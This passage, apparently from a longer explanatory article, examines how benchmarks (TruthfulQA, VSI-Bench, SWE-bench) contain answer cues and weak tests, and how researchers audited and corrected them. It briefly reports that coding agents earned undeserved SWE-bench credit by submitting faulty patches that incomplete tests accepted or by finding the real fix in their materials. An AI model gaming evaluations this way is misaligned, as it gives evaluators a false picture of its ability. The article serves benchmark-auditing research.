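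*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures how often language models repeat false beliefs. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. GPT-3 answered, falsely, that it can help. Models learn from text in which people repeat such beliefs, so a model that imitates the text well may repeat them too. The best model in 2021 gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

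In the main version of the test, models answer in their own words and people judge the answers. To make judging easier, Lin and colleagues listed true and false reference answers for each question, including many variations. For a question about where Walt Disney's body is, the true answers place it in a particular cemetery, in Glendale, in California or in the U.S. The false answers include claims that the body is frozen or lies under Disneyland.

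The multiple-choice version turns these lists into options. In a common form called MC1, each question has one true answer and usually four or five false ones. The original scoring program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer after the question and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without ever showing the model all the options together. Later, many people instead showed the model all the options and asked it to pick one. This lets the model compare the options, which can give away the answer.

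Multiple-choice TruthfulQA became a standard leaderboard test because a program can mark it easily. *TruthfulQA-MC*, a data page from the Stanford group AIMS, preserves the MC1 results of 150 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

### Turner's decision tree

In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner describes two tricks for answering MC1 questions without knowing any facts. One question is whether water can turn into wine. The four options are a plain no, a plain yes, yes because miracles allow it, and yes because Jesus did it.

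The first trick is to eliminate any option that implies another option, because only one can be right. If Jesus turned water into wine, then water can turn into wine, and the plain yes would also be right. Both answers with a reason must therefore be wrong, which leaves the plain yes and the plain no. The second trick is to pick the odd one out, which here is the only no among the four options.

The decision tree applies both tricks, then picks at random from the smaller set of remaining options. In the example, the second trick leaves only the plain "no", which is correct. Both tricks work because the false answers are often variations on one misconception. These variations helped people judge free-form answers, but as multiple-choice options they make the true answer stand out.

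Turner analysed 256 questions and found only 37 on which neither trick worked.

| Method | Accuracy on MC1 |
| --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 22.4% |
| GPT-4 at its release | 60% |
| Decision tree, with Gemini 1.5 Pro applying the tricks | 66.6% |
| Always picking the odd one out | 73% |
| Decision tree in theory | 79.6% |
| Best result known in November 2024 | 80.8% |

The 79.6% depends on a person's judgement of which options each trick eliminates, and Turner later noted that an error in labelling the first trick may have made the figure slightly too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the tricks less reliably but still got two thirds of the answers right without seeing the questions.

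### The two-option version

Turner showed a draft to the benchmark's creators, who responded with a corrected version. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) kept one true and one false answer per question, so that neither is the odd one out. They chose the false answer by hand to express the main misconception, and matched its length and format to the true answer where possible. The new version has 790 questions because it leaves out 27 that have no suitable false answer.

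Evans and colleagues tested several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, on both versions. The two sets of scores were very highly correlated. Most models did significantly better on the new version, which has two options, and none did much worse. If the old version's extra options had helped models find the answer, capable models should have done better on that version. Evans and colleagues concluded that models had not exploited the weakness much and that the old results were probably valid. They still recommended the new version because future models might exploit the weakness.

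Their argument rules out heavy use of the tricks better than it rules out moderate use, because guessing is also easier with the new version's two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 69% on the old version and 80% on the new one. If it picked the odd one out whenever it didn't know, and was right 73% of the time, it would score 89% on the old version, and comparing the two scores would reveal the problem. But if the tricks raised its success on those questions from 22% to only 50%, it would score 80% on both versions, and the comparison would not reveal that its old score was 11 points too high.

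The high correlation is more direct evidence about the ranking. If some models had used the tricks far more than others, their scores should have dropped relative to the others' when the tricks stopped working. But the comparison covers only a limited set of models from one period, none of which had seen solved examples. Turner also lists a score of 95.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro after it had seen 256 examples. The model may have learned the cues from them, or just that the test is about misconceptions.

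### What the two remaining options give away

The two-option version still had unintended cues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the true answer from the two options alone. It reached 83% accuracy on questions it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of that 83% may come from factual knowledge, since a model can identify a claim about Disney's frozen body as false without the question. Namjoo and colleagues therefore used a classifier with no factual knowledge. Its only inputs are six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negation words it contains, how much hedging it contains, its word count, its average word length, and the share of its words that are distinct. The first four differ between true and false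 answers as follows.

| Feature | True answers | False answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opens with a negation | 25% | 6% |
| Negation words per answer | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Hedging words, such as "may" or "often", as a share of all words | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Words per answer | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The classifier is a logistic regression. It converts each feature to a standard scale, giving a value $z_f$, multiplies it by a weight $\beta_f$ and turns the sum into a probability:

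$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f z_f)}}.$$

Namjoo and colleagues trained the classifier on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every question. They kept both answers to a question in the same part. The classifier labelled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly.

Most of this comes from negation. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and in no false ones. A simple rule shows how much the opening words alone are worth. Suppose a program picks the answer that opens with a negation, and guesses if both or neither do. If $p_T$ and $p_F$ are the shares of true and false answers that open with a negation, its expected score is

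$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_T - p_F}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.25 - 0.06}{2} = 59.5\%.$$

The cue comes partly from the subject matter. People wrongly believe that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis, so when a question asks what happens if you do, the natural true answer is that nothing in particular happens. Namjoo and colleagues accept that negative answers to such questions are often appropriate, but they object that a test of truthfulness shouldn't let a program gain so much by preferring them.

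On the two-option version, the six-feature classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.715. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. For example, if three true answers score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the true answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

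### How Audit-Prune removes pairs

Namjoo and colleagues' correction, Audit-Prune, treats each question's true and false answers as a pair and deletes questions until the classifier does little better than chance.

1. **Score.** Train the classifier on all the pairs still in the dataset, then give each pair a score for how much it strengthens the cues.
2. **Remove.** Delete the pair with the highest score.
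3. **Refit.** Train the classifier again on the remaining pairs, and recalculate the scores and the AUC.
4. **Stop.** Repeat the removal and refitting until the AUC is at or below a chosen threshold.
5. **Add back.** Go through the deleted pairs in order and restore any pair that keeps the AUC at or below the threshold. Repeat until no more pairs can return.

The score of pair $i$ is

$$b_i = \sum_{f=1}^{6} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}.$$

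Here $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the true answer's value on feature $f$ minus the false answer's, in standard deviations, and $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is its average over the whole dataset. The last factor is 1 if the two have the same sign and 0 otherwise, so a feature adds to the score only if the pair follows the dataset's general pattern. It adds more if the difference is larger or the classifier relies more on that feature.

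In an invented example, the classifier uses only two features, negation count with a weight of 1.2 and length with a weight of 0.3. True answers in the dataset tend to have more negations and more words. In pair A, the true answer has more negations, by 1.5 standard deviations, but fewer words. The pair's score is $1.2 \times 1.5 = 1.8$, and length adds nothing because the true answer is the shorter one. In pair B, the answers have equally many negations, but the true one is longer by 0.8 standard deviations, so the score is $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. The algorithm deletes pair A first because its score is higher.

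Refitting makes a large difference. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. One likely reason is that deleting too many pairs with a negation in the true answer makes negation a sign of a false answer, a side effect that Gururangan and colleagues had warned about.

Namjoo and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.53. They cut the dataset from 790 pairs to 387, then restored 89, so the final version has 476 pairs, or 60% of the original. On this version, the AUC is 0.528 and the classifier's accuracy is 52.2%.

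Namjoo and colleagues describe the deletions as broad because every category keeps at least one pair, but the deletions also changed the mix of topics, so the corrected version is a slightly different test. Only 33 of the 99 pairs about superstitions, myths, fiction and the paranormal remain, compared with 39 of the 46 in the categories about mixing up people, places or other things. The true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens, so removing the cue also removes many of these questions.

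The low AUC also gives little evidence about other cues, because Audit-Prune deletes pairs until these six features stop predicting the correct answer. Namjoo and colleagues found that AFLite, an adversarial filter that uses a general numerical representation of the text, left an AUC of 0.603 with the same number of pairs. But they measured this AUC with the six features that Audit-Prune targets, which favours their own method. A better check would be to train a model such as Qwen3-4B on the options of the 476 pairs and see how far its score falls below 83%.

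GoldenSwag shows why that check matters. It was intended as a corrected subset of HellaSwag, a test in which models choose how a text continues. Without extra training, models that saw only the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained on the options reached 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

### Did the order of the models depend on the cue?

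Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 openly available models on all 790 pairs and on the subset of 476. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.915 and Kendall's tau is 0.827, so about eight of the 91 pairs of models changed order. Some of the agreement is due to the overlap between the two sets.

A random-removal control used 50 random subsets of 476 pairs. The average rho was 0.961 and the average tau 0.910, which corresponds to about four pairs of models changing order. The cleaned version changed the ranking about twice as much as the average random deletion. However, 8% of the random subsets had a lower rho than the cleaned version, so chance could explain the difference. A slightly looser threshold, which kept 497 pairs, left the order almost unchanged (rho 0.991), which would be unlikely if the cue had a strong influence on the ranking.

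The choice of models limits this result. The 14 models range from a small version of GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-14B, and none is close to the best models of 2026. Lin and colleagues found in 2021 that no model they tested was significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions, and several of the 14 are of similar age and size. Models that score near chance can easily swap ranks through random variation. Researchers could run a larger test by re-scoring the stored results of 150 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on the 476 questions alone, although those results come from the older MC1 format.

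A dataset can contain a cue that the ranked models don't use. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options per question, where guessing would score 10%. Given only the options, the model scored 41% after training on them but 23% without that training.

Even when models use a cue, their ranking may not depend on it. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (2024) tested twelve language models on a collection of multiple-choice questions and on a contrast set, where ignoring the question lowers a model's score. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both, with a rank correlation (tau) of 0.88 when they saw five solved examples and 0.91 when they saw ten. The models that ranked higher on the original questions also tended to do better when they saw only the options, but if they had owed their ranks to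 the cues, they should have dropped on the contrast set.

Removing the answer options altogether can have a larger effect. Chandak and colleagues had models answer MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, in their own words, and used another model to compare each response with the correct answer. The rankings of several models changed significantly. Some open models fell, while several of OpenAI's smaller GPT models rose. The models that fell had not necessarily used unintended cues, because producing an answer is a different skill from recognising one.

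### When a model trains on the cue

The cue matters more when someone uses TruthfulQA as training data. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers, each built on the internal representations of a language model, to tell true statements from false ones. They trained one version on the full dataset and another on the 476 pairs, then tested both on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and extra length typical of true answers. For example, a false answer about juice cleanses begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice".

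| Classifier built on | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on the cleaned 476 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 73.3% |

The table shows the five classifiers that improved significantly with the cleaned data; the other four of the nine did not change significantly. After training on the full dataset, the first four listed scored below the 50% expected by chance, so the training had led them towards wrong answers. Two of the five still scored below 50% with the cleaned data, which suggests that they had still learned the cue to some extent. On another 131 pairs, whose answers a language model had written without aiming for any particular style, none of the nine changed significantly. The cleaning therefore seems to have reduced reliance on the cue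 without lowering accuracy much elsewhere.

### The same six features on other benchmarks

Namjoo and colleagues applied the same audit to thirteen other benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | AUC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval QA | Spotting made-up answers | 0.973 | 94.4% |
| MedHallu | Spotting made-up medical answers | 0.821 | 74.2% |
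| TruthfulQA, two options | Misconceptions | 0.715 | 68.9% |
| MultiNLI | Inference between sentences | 0.641 | 62.2% |
| SNLI | Inference between sentences | 0.591 | 55.8% |
| FEVER | Checking factual claims | 0.578 | 54.8% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.542 | 75.0% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 0.509 | 50.2% |

The AUC is the better measure here. The 75% for OpenBookQA is only its majority-class baseline, because three of every four options are wrong. The AUC of 0.542 shows that the six features contain little information about which option is right.

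The audit can miss many cues. Its AUC on SNLI is only 0.591, but Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier did far better by using particular words, many of which the six features do not cover.

*HaluEval* (2023) has the strongest cue. ChatGPT wrote its false answers, and the more difficult ones were selected, but they are still much longer than the correct ones, averaging 11.2 words against 2.3 in the question-answering part. Without the length and word-variety features, the AUC falls from 0.973 to 0.544.

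Turner's collaborator Mark Kurzeja had noticed the same problem. A rule that labels every answer longer than 27 characters as made up is right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 62.6%, about 30 points lower than the rule, so it evidently made little use of answer length.

Length may be real evidence of a false answer in some settings. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the false answers language models give in ordinary testing also tend to be longer, and that length alone can match more sophisticated detection methods. A detector that relies on length could be useful in practice, but it would wrongly flag long correct answers.

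The cue can carry over to other benchmarks. In HaluBench, a later test of hallucination detectors, 10,000 of the 14,900 items come directly from HaluEval. The six features have an AUC of 0.971 on those 10,000 items.

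## VSI-Bench: video questions that can be answered without the video

VSI-Bench contains questions about filmed rooms, but a program can often answer them without the video because rooms are similar. Most dishwashers, for example, are about the same size, so the usual size is a good guess. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how well such guesses score and then removed more than half of the questions.

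*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about 288 videos of real homes, offices, laboratories and factories. The videos come with three-dimensional scans and labelled objects, so a program could generate most questions by filling templates with facts from the scans. Four of the eight tasks require a number as the answer: the count of one kind of object, the length of an object, the distance between two objects, or the size of the room. The other four use multiple-choice questions about directions, relative distances, routes and the order in which objects appear.

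Numerical answers earn partial credit, called mean relative accuracy. For an answer $\hat y$ and a true value $y$,

$$\text{MRA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\theta}\mathbf{1}\left\{\frac{|\hat y - y|}{y} < 1-\theta\right\}, \qquad \theta = 0.50, 0.55, \dots, 0.95.$$

If a model estimates a 200 cm sofa at 164 cm, it is off by 18%. That is within seven of the ten tolerances, which run from 50% down to 5%, so the answer scores 0.7.

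People scored 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points more than the best model of 2024. They were nearly perfect on order and direction but much weaker on measurements.

### Typical rooms and typical objects

Over half of the counting questions have the answer "2", partly because Yang and colleagues left out objects that occur only once in a room, which made two the lowest possible count. According to *ReVSI* (2026), which describes a rebuilt version of the benchmark, always answering "2" scores 62%. Partial credit raises this score, because "2" earns 0.4 when the true count is 3.

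The size questions ask for an object's longest dimension, and some kinds of object hardly vary.

| Object | Average size | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dishwasher | 90.4 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Washer | 87.1 cm | 5.0 cm |
| Bed | 216.1 cm | 17.2 cm |
| Ceiling light | 71.8 cm | 55.8 cm |
| Radiator | 146.3 cm | 110.4 cm |

Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict an object's size from its category and the sizes of other objects in that category. It scored 61.4% without any video. *SSR* (2026) lists a human score of 60.4% on this task. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who watched the videos but didn't have average sizes from the benchmark's answers.

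Such a table also helps models that are given the video. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) added the benchmark's average sizes to the prompt of a 7-billion-parameter video model, and its score on object size rose from 47% to 64%.

It's debatable whether knowing the usual size of a dishwasher is an unintended cue. Yang and colleagues count common sense about sizes as part of spatial reasoning, since knowing the height of a drinks can lets a person judge the size of things next to it. But if most objects have their usual size, a model can score well by recalling sizes, so a high score is weak evidence that it can measure anything in a video.

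### The Test-set Stress-Test

The usual check for such cues is a blind test, a partial-input baseline in which the model gets the question but no picture or video. VSI-Bench seemed to pass this test, since Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 14.5% blind and 34.0% with the video. However, a program that gives the most common answer for each task also scores 34.0%. *Cambrian-S* (2025) reports a blind score of 17.4% for another model.

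A model that hasn't been trained on this benchmark doesn't know which answers are common in it. In the 2024 tests, LongVILA-8B happened to favour "2" and got 47.5% on counting without the video. Other models had no reason to favour "2", but they could easily have learned to.

Brown and colleagues' Test-set Stress-Test therefore trains the blind model before testing it.

1. **Split.** Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
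2. **Train.** Fine-tune a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds. The model never sees a video.
3. **Score.** Test it on the fifth fold. A multiple-choice question scores the probability that the model gives to the right option, and a numerical question scores its mean relative accuracy.
4. **Repeat.** Start again with a fresh copy of the model and a different fold held out, until every question has a score from a model that did not train on it.
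5. **Compare.** Average the scores and subtract what the same model scored before any training.

On VSI-Bench, Qwen2-7B scored 24.7% before training and 42.7% after. The gain cannot come from memorising answers to individual questions, because each model is tested only on questions it has not seen. But questions about the same video can fall into different folds, so training on one might help a model answer another. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a scene in the same fold, the gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

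Brown and colleagues ran the same test on several other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Blind, before training | Blind, after training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VSI-Bench | 24.7% | 42.7% | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (spatial questions about images) | 47.3% | 60.3% | +13.1 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2% | 33.4% | +4.1 |
| MMStar (selected to require the image) | 24.2% | 29.5% | +5.4 |
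| MMMU (academic questions with images) | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

CV-Bench also uses templates. Some of its questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 such questions that mention them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

MMMU has the opposite problem. GPT-4o correctly answers 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, far more than on VSI-Bench, but training Qwen2-7B on the other folds barely improves its score. A model that learned enough medicine or economics in pretraining can apparently answer many of these questions from the text alone, so rebalancing the answers would not fix the problem.

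Comparing VSI-Bench with MMStar shows more clearly how much training raises a model's score when it has no visual input. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scores almost the same on MMStar (24.2%) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%). Fine-tuning adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

Models on a leaderboard can learn these cues without seeing the test answers, because developers often train them on questions that they generate from other rooms with the same templates. Brown and colleagues did this with 10,000 questions and a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7% to 57.1%) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9% to 44.7%). Someone who saw only the gain with the video would probably conclude that the model had become much better at understanding space.

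### Removing more than half of the questions

To build the corrected subset, VSI-Bench-Debiased, Brown and colleagues wrote separate filters for each type of question. The filters use only statistics about the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. They removed 2,768 questions and kept 2,362.

The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B lost more on the subset without the video than with it.

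| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | With video | Without video | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 5,130 questions | 57.1% | 44.7% | 12.4 |
| Corrected subset | 48.7% | 32.0% | 16.7 |

As a control, Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions at random in each of ten trials. The difference between the two scores stayed at 12.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the smaller number of questions does not explain the increase to 16.7. For Cambrian-S, a model trained for spatial questions, the filters widened the difference from 19.2 to 26.0, while random removal gave a difference of 19.4.

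The drop from 57.1% to 48.7% is harder to interpret. Without fine-tuning, the same model's score with the video also fell by over five points, although it had never trained on VSI-Bench's templates. The filters tend to keep questions with unusual answers, which are probably harder for anyone with sensible expectations about rooms. Some cues also remain in the subset, where fine-tuning still raises the blind score from 20.3% to 32.0%. Brown and colleagues did not repeat the stress test on the subset.

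They also tried to automate the removal with Iterative Bias Pruning, which takes its loop from AFLite. It works much like Audit-Prune but deletes the questions that the blind model answers best. When it deleted 54% of the questions, working within each question type, the difference for the fine-tuned model grew to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, more than with random removal but less than with the hand-written filters.

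Removing 100 MMMU questions in this way changed the difference for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range produced by 1,000 random removals. A change this small is expected if MMMU has few learnable cues. But LLaVA-OneVision-7B's difference also barely changed on the corrected VSI-Bench subset, so the model might not have shown an effect on MMMU even if there were many cues.

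Researchers can also correct a dataset of questions about pictures without deleting questions. The first version of VQA, a 2015 benchmark of questions about images, had strong language cues, and Goyal and colleagues corrected it in 2017. According to Brown and colleagues, version 2 pairs each question with two similar images that lead to different answers. A model that ignores the image gets at most one of the two right, as with Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments. Researchers could do the same for counting in VSI-Bench by asking how many chairs are in each of two rooms with different numbers of chairs.

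### The order of seven models

Brown and colleagues list scores for seven models on both versions. The places in brackets follow from the scores with the video.

| Model | All questions, with video | Subset, with video | All questions, blind | Subset, blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cambrian-S | 66.1% (1) | 58.3% (1) | 46.9% | 32.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned | 57.1% (2) | 48.7% (2) | 44.7% | 32.0% |
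| InternVL2.5-26B | 45.3% (3) | 38.4% (4) | 32.5% | 25.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 44.0% (4) | 37.5% (5) | 31.6% | 24.2% |
| InternVL3-9B | 43.6% (5) | 41.5% (3) | 32.5% | 28.2% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 37.0% (6) | 31.9% (6) | 25.9% | 20.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 35.9% (7) | 29.6% (7) | 27.0% | 21.2% |

InternVL3-9B passes two models, and the other models keep their relative order. Two of the 21 model pairs switch order, so Kendall's tau is $(19-2)/21 = 0.81$. Spearman's rho is 0.89.

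The two leading models had the highest blind scores, and their scores dropped the most on the subset, both with and without the video. They stayed ahead of the other models because their leads were large. The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B was 11.8 points ahead of third place on the full benchmark and 7.2 points ahead on the subset.

InternVL3-9B scored 1.7 points below InternVL2.5-26B on the full benchmark but 3.1 points above it on the subset, a swing of 4.8 points. Deleting half the questions at random would typically change the difference between two such models by about one point, so the swing is probably not noise. But it doesn't show that InternVL3-9B makes better use of the video. Without the video, the two models tied on the full benchmark, and InternVL3-9B led by the same 3.1 points on the subset.

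The mix of question types could explain some of this. The filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction, which have three possible answers, but only 2.3% of the easy ones, where the answer is left or right.

| Question type | Share of all questions | Share of the subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction, easy | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Direction, medium | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Direction, hard | 7.3% | 4.9% |
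| Object size | 18.6% | 14.9% |
| Room size | 5.6% | 8.5% |

Scores in the seven-model comparison are averages over questions, so a model that is relatively good at the question types whose share grew will rise relative to the others even if no cue matters. About 12% of the weight moved between types. The new mix alone could lift InternVL3-9B past InternVL2.5-26B if InternVL3-9B's advantage were about 14 points larger on the types that grew than on those that shrank, which is quite possible for two models of different generations. Explaining the whole swing would require a difference of about 40 points, so the choice of questions within each type probably mattered as well.

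Brown and colleagues don't give the seven models' scores by question type, so it is unclear how much of the change in scores came from the different mix of question types. They released the subset as a separate test rather than a replacement for VSI-Bench, partly because the mix had shifted.

### Other models and a rebuilt benchmark

The order is more stable in *SSR*'s table, where seven models rank in the same order on the full benchmark and the subset. Their scores on the full benchmark range from 27.0% for SmolVLM2 to 73.9% for SSR-3D.

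The number of video frames a model receives can matter more than the correction. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared Cambrian-S-7B with their own model, SenseNova-SI.

| Frames per video | Cambrian-S-7B, full | SenseNova-SI, full | Cambrian-S-7B, subset | SenseNova-SI, subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 63.6% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 62.8% |
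| 128 | 67.5% | 66.3% | 59.9% | 59.7% |

SenseNova-SI leads on both versions with 32 frames, and Cambrian-S-7B leads on both with 128, though by only 0.2 points on the subset. *SSR* reports 56.3% for Cambrian-S-7B on the subset, 3.6 points below the best figure here, which is another reason not to read much into small differences between papers.

Developers now cite small drops on the subset as evidence that their models don't rely on cues. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) makes this argument for two models that each lost 6.3 points. But most of Brown and colleagues' seven models lost between five and eight points when given the video, including models that showed little sign of having learned the cues. Scores without the video on each version would be much better evidence.

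The order changes more on ReVSI, whose creators measured and labelled the objects again, added rooms and wrote new questions with more varied answers. Nine general-purpose models have scores on the seven tasks that the two benchmarks share. Averaged over these tasks, Qwen3-VL-32B leads on VSI-Bench with 61.8% and Gemini 3 Pro is fourth with 57.2%. On ReVSI, Gemini 3 Pro leads with 60.9% and Qwen3-VL-32B is fourth with 53.3%. Tau for all nine is 0.44. (*ReVSI* itself prints a VSI-Bench average of 60.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, which seems to include the eighth task.)

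Counting contributes a lot to this reversal. Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.3% on VSI-Bench's counting questions and 60.1% on ReVSI's, while Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 74.0% to 46.9%. Always answering "2" would score 62% on VSI-Bench's counting questions. This cue doesn't fully explain the reversal, because some of VSI-Bench's labels were also wrong. The scans sometimes lacked objects that are visible in the video, so a model that counted correctly could lose points.

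ReVSI also tested directly whether models answer from learned patterns instead of the video. It removed every frame that showed the object in question, so that the right count was always zero. GPT-5.2 answered zero 74.0% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%, Qwen3-VL-32B 50.5% and Cambrian-S-7B 1.1%. InternVL3.5-38B answered zero 9.1% of the time, and almost never did so even when the video was entirely black. Zero is probably never a correct answer in the data used to fine-tune models on questions like VSI-Bench's, which may explain part of their failure, but the same error would still be a problem in a robot.

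Newer models still score much higher on the original VSI-Bench than on ReVSI. *DK-VLM* (October 2026) reports 74.3% and 58.3%, respectively, for its best model.

### Different filters remove different questions

Equally reasonable methods could have produced a quite different corrected subset. Brown and colleagues compared the 200 questions that their language model would remove with the 1,000 that their random forest would remove. The two lists shared only 68 out of 1,132 distinct questions. Their unequal lengths explain some of the mismatch, but even when both have 200 questions, they share only about 19, compared with about eight for two random lists of that length.

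The two methods differ even in which types of question they identify as problematic. The random forest would remove 31.2% of the object-size questions, and the language model would remove 0.4%. This may be because Brown and colleagues ranked the language model's questions by how much training had improved its answers. If a model can already estimate the size of a dishwasher, training on the other folds will improve its answer little. The random forest starts without such knowledge, and they ranked its questions by its score alone.

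Replacing Qwen2-7B with another language model, LLaMA-3-8B, also changed the list. The two versions shared about 60% of their top 1,000 questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct subset. The seven-model ranking therefore applies to one set of filters, and nobody has published the same ranking for the alternatives.

These filters can't find cues in the video itself, because the blind model never sees the video. Such cues may be common. The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) reports that 90% of the shortcuts in one dataset based on VQA combined words in the question with things in the image.

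The successors to VSI-Bench have the same weakness. In one of them, VSI-Super-Recall, a model has to recall what it saw in a long video into which people have edited an unusual object at four points. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) reports that a program can solve this test almost perfectly by examining each frame separately, with no memory of the room. The companion test asks for the number of objects across several rooms. The camera never returns to a room, so a system can add each new count to the total without checking whether it has been there before.

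## SWE-bench: code that passes weak tests and fixes found in the repository

Brown and colleagues corrected VSI-Bench by deleting questions. In SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, researchers can keep every task and submitted answer and correct only the marking. Systems have earned undeserved scores on it mainly by writing faulty code that incomplete tests accepted or by finding the real fix in the materials they received. Stricter tests can expose faulty code but not a copied fix, because the copied fix works.

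### How the tests judge a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, such as the web framework Django. Each task starts from an issue, a public bug report or request that the project's developers later resolved. The system under test is an agent, a language model with software that lets it read files and run commands. The agent gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to that code.

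The project's own tests then check the patch. Each test is a small program that runs part of the code and checks the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue. The second passes both before and after the developers' fix, and checks that the patch has not broken anything else. The agent sees neither group, and it gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

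Most leaderboard results are for two smaller sets. SWE-bench Lite has 300 fairly self-contained tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 and was itself created to correct problems in the original benchmark. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable, human-validated subset. Software developers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, mainly looking for vague descriptions and tests that would reject good patches. Tests that would accept bad patches are much harder to notice, because the reviewer has to imagine a mistake that nobody has made yet.

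### UTBoost: wrong patches that passed

Developers usually write tests to check their own fix, so the tests may miss mistakes that someone else would make. One task, from the charting library seaborn, is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The project's test covers only data in which both inputs have missing values. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that passed this test but stopped with an error when only x had missing values.

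Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for such cases automatically. They used the language model GPT-4o to read each issue, find a suitable place in the project for a new test, and write one. They ran the new tests on the developers' fix and on the agents' accepted patches. If a patch behaved differently from the fix, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had been too weak.

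They also found a fault in the marking program, which reads a log to determine which tests passed. It misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the name of a test as "Regression for #9362", which was a remark printed below the name. Such errors affected more than half of the tasks in both sets and let some wrong patches pass.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues corrected both problems and re-scored the patches that teams had already submitted.

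| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaderboard entries re-scored | 44 | 45 |
| Tasks with incomplete tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Wrong patches found by the new tests | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches found by reading the log correctly | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches in total | 176 | 169 |
| Entries whose rank changed | 18 (40.9%) | 11 (24.4%) |

Some wrong patches appear in both counts, so the counts add up to more than the totals. On SWE-bench Verified, the faulty log reader accounts for almost as many wrong patches as the weak tests do.

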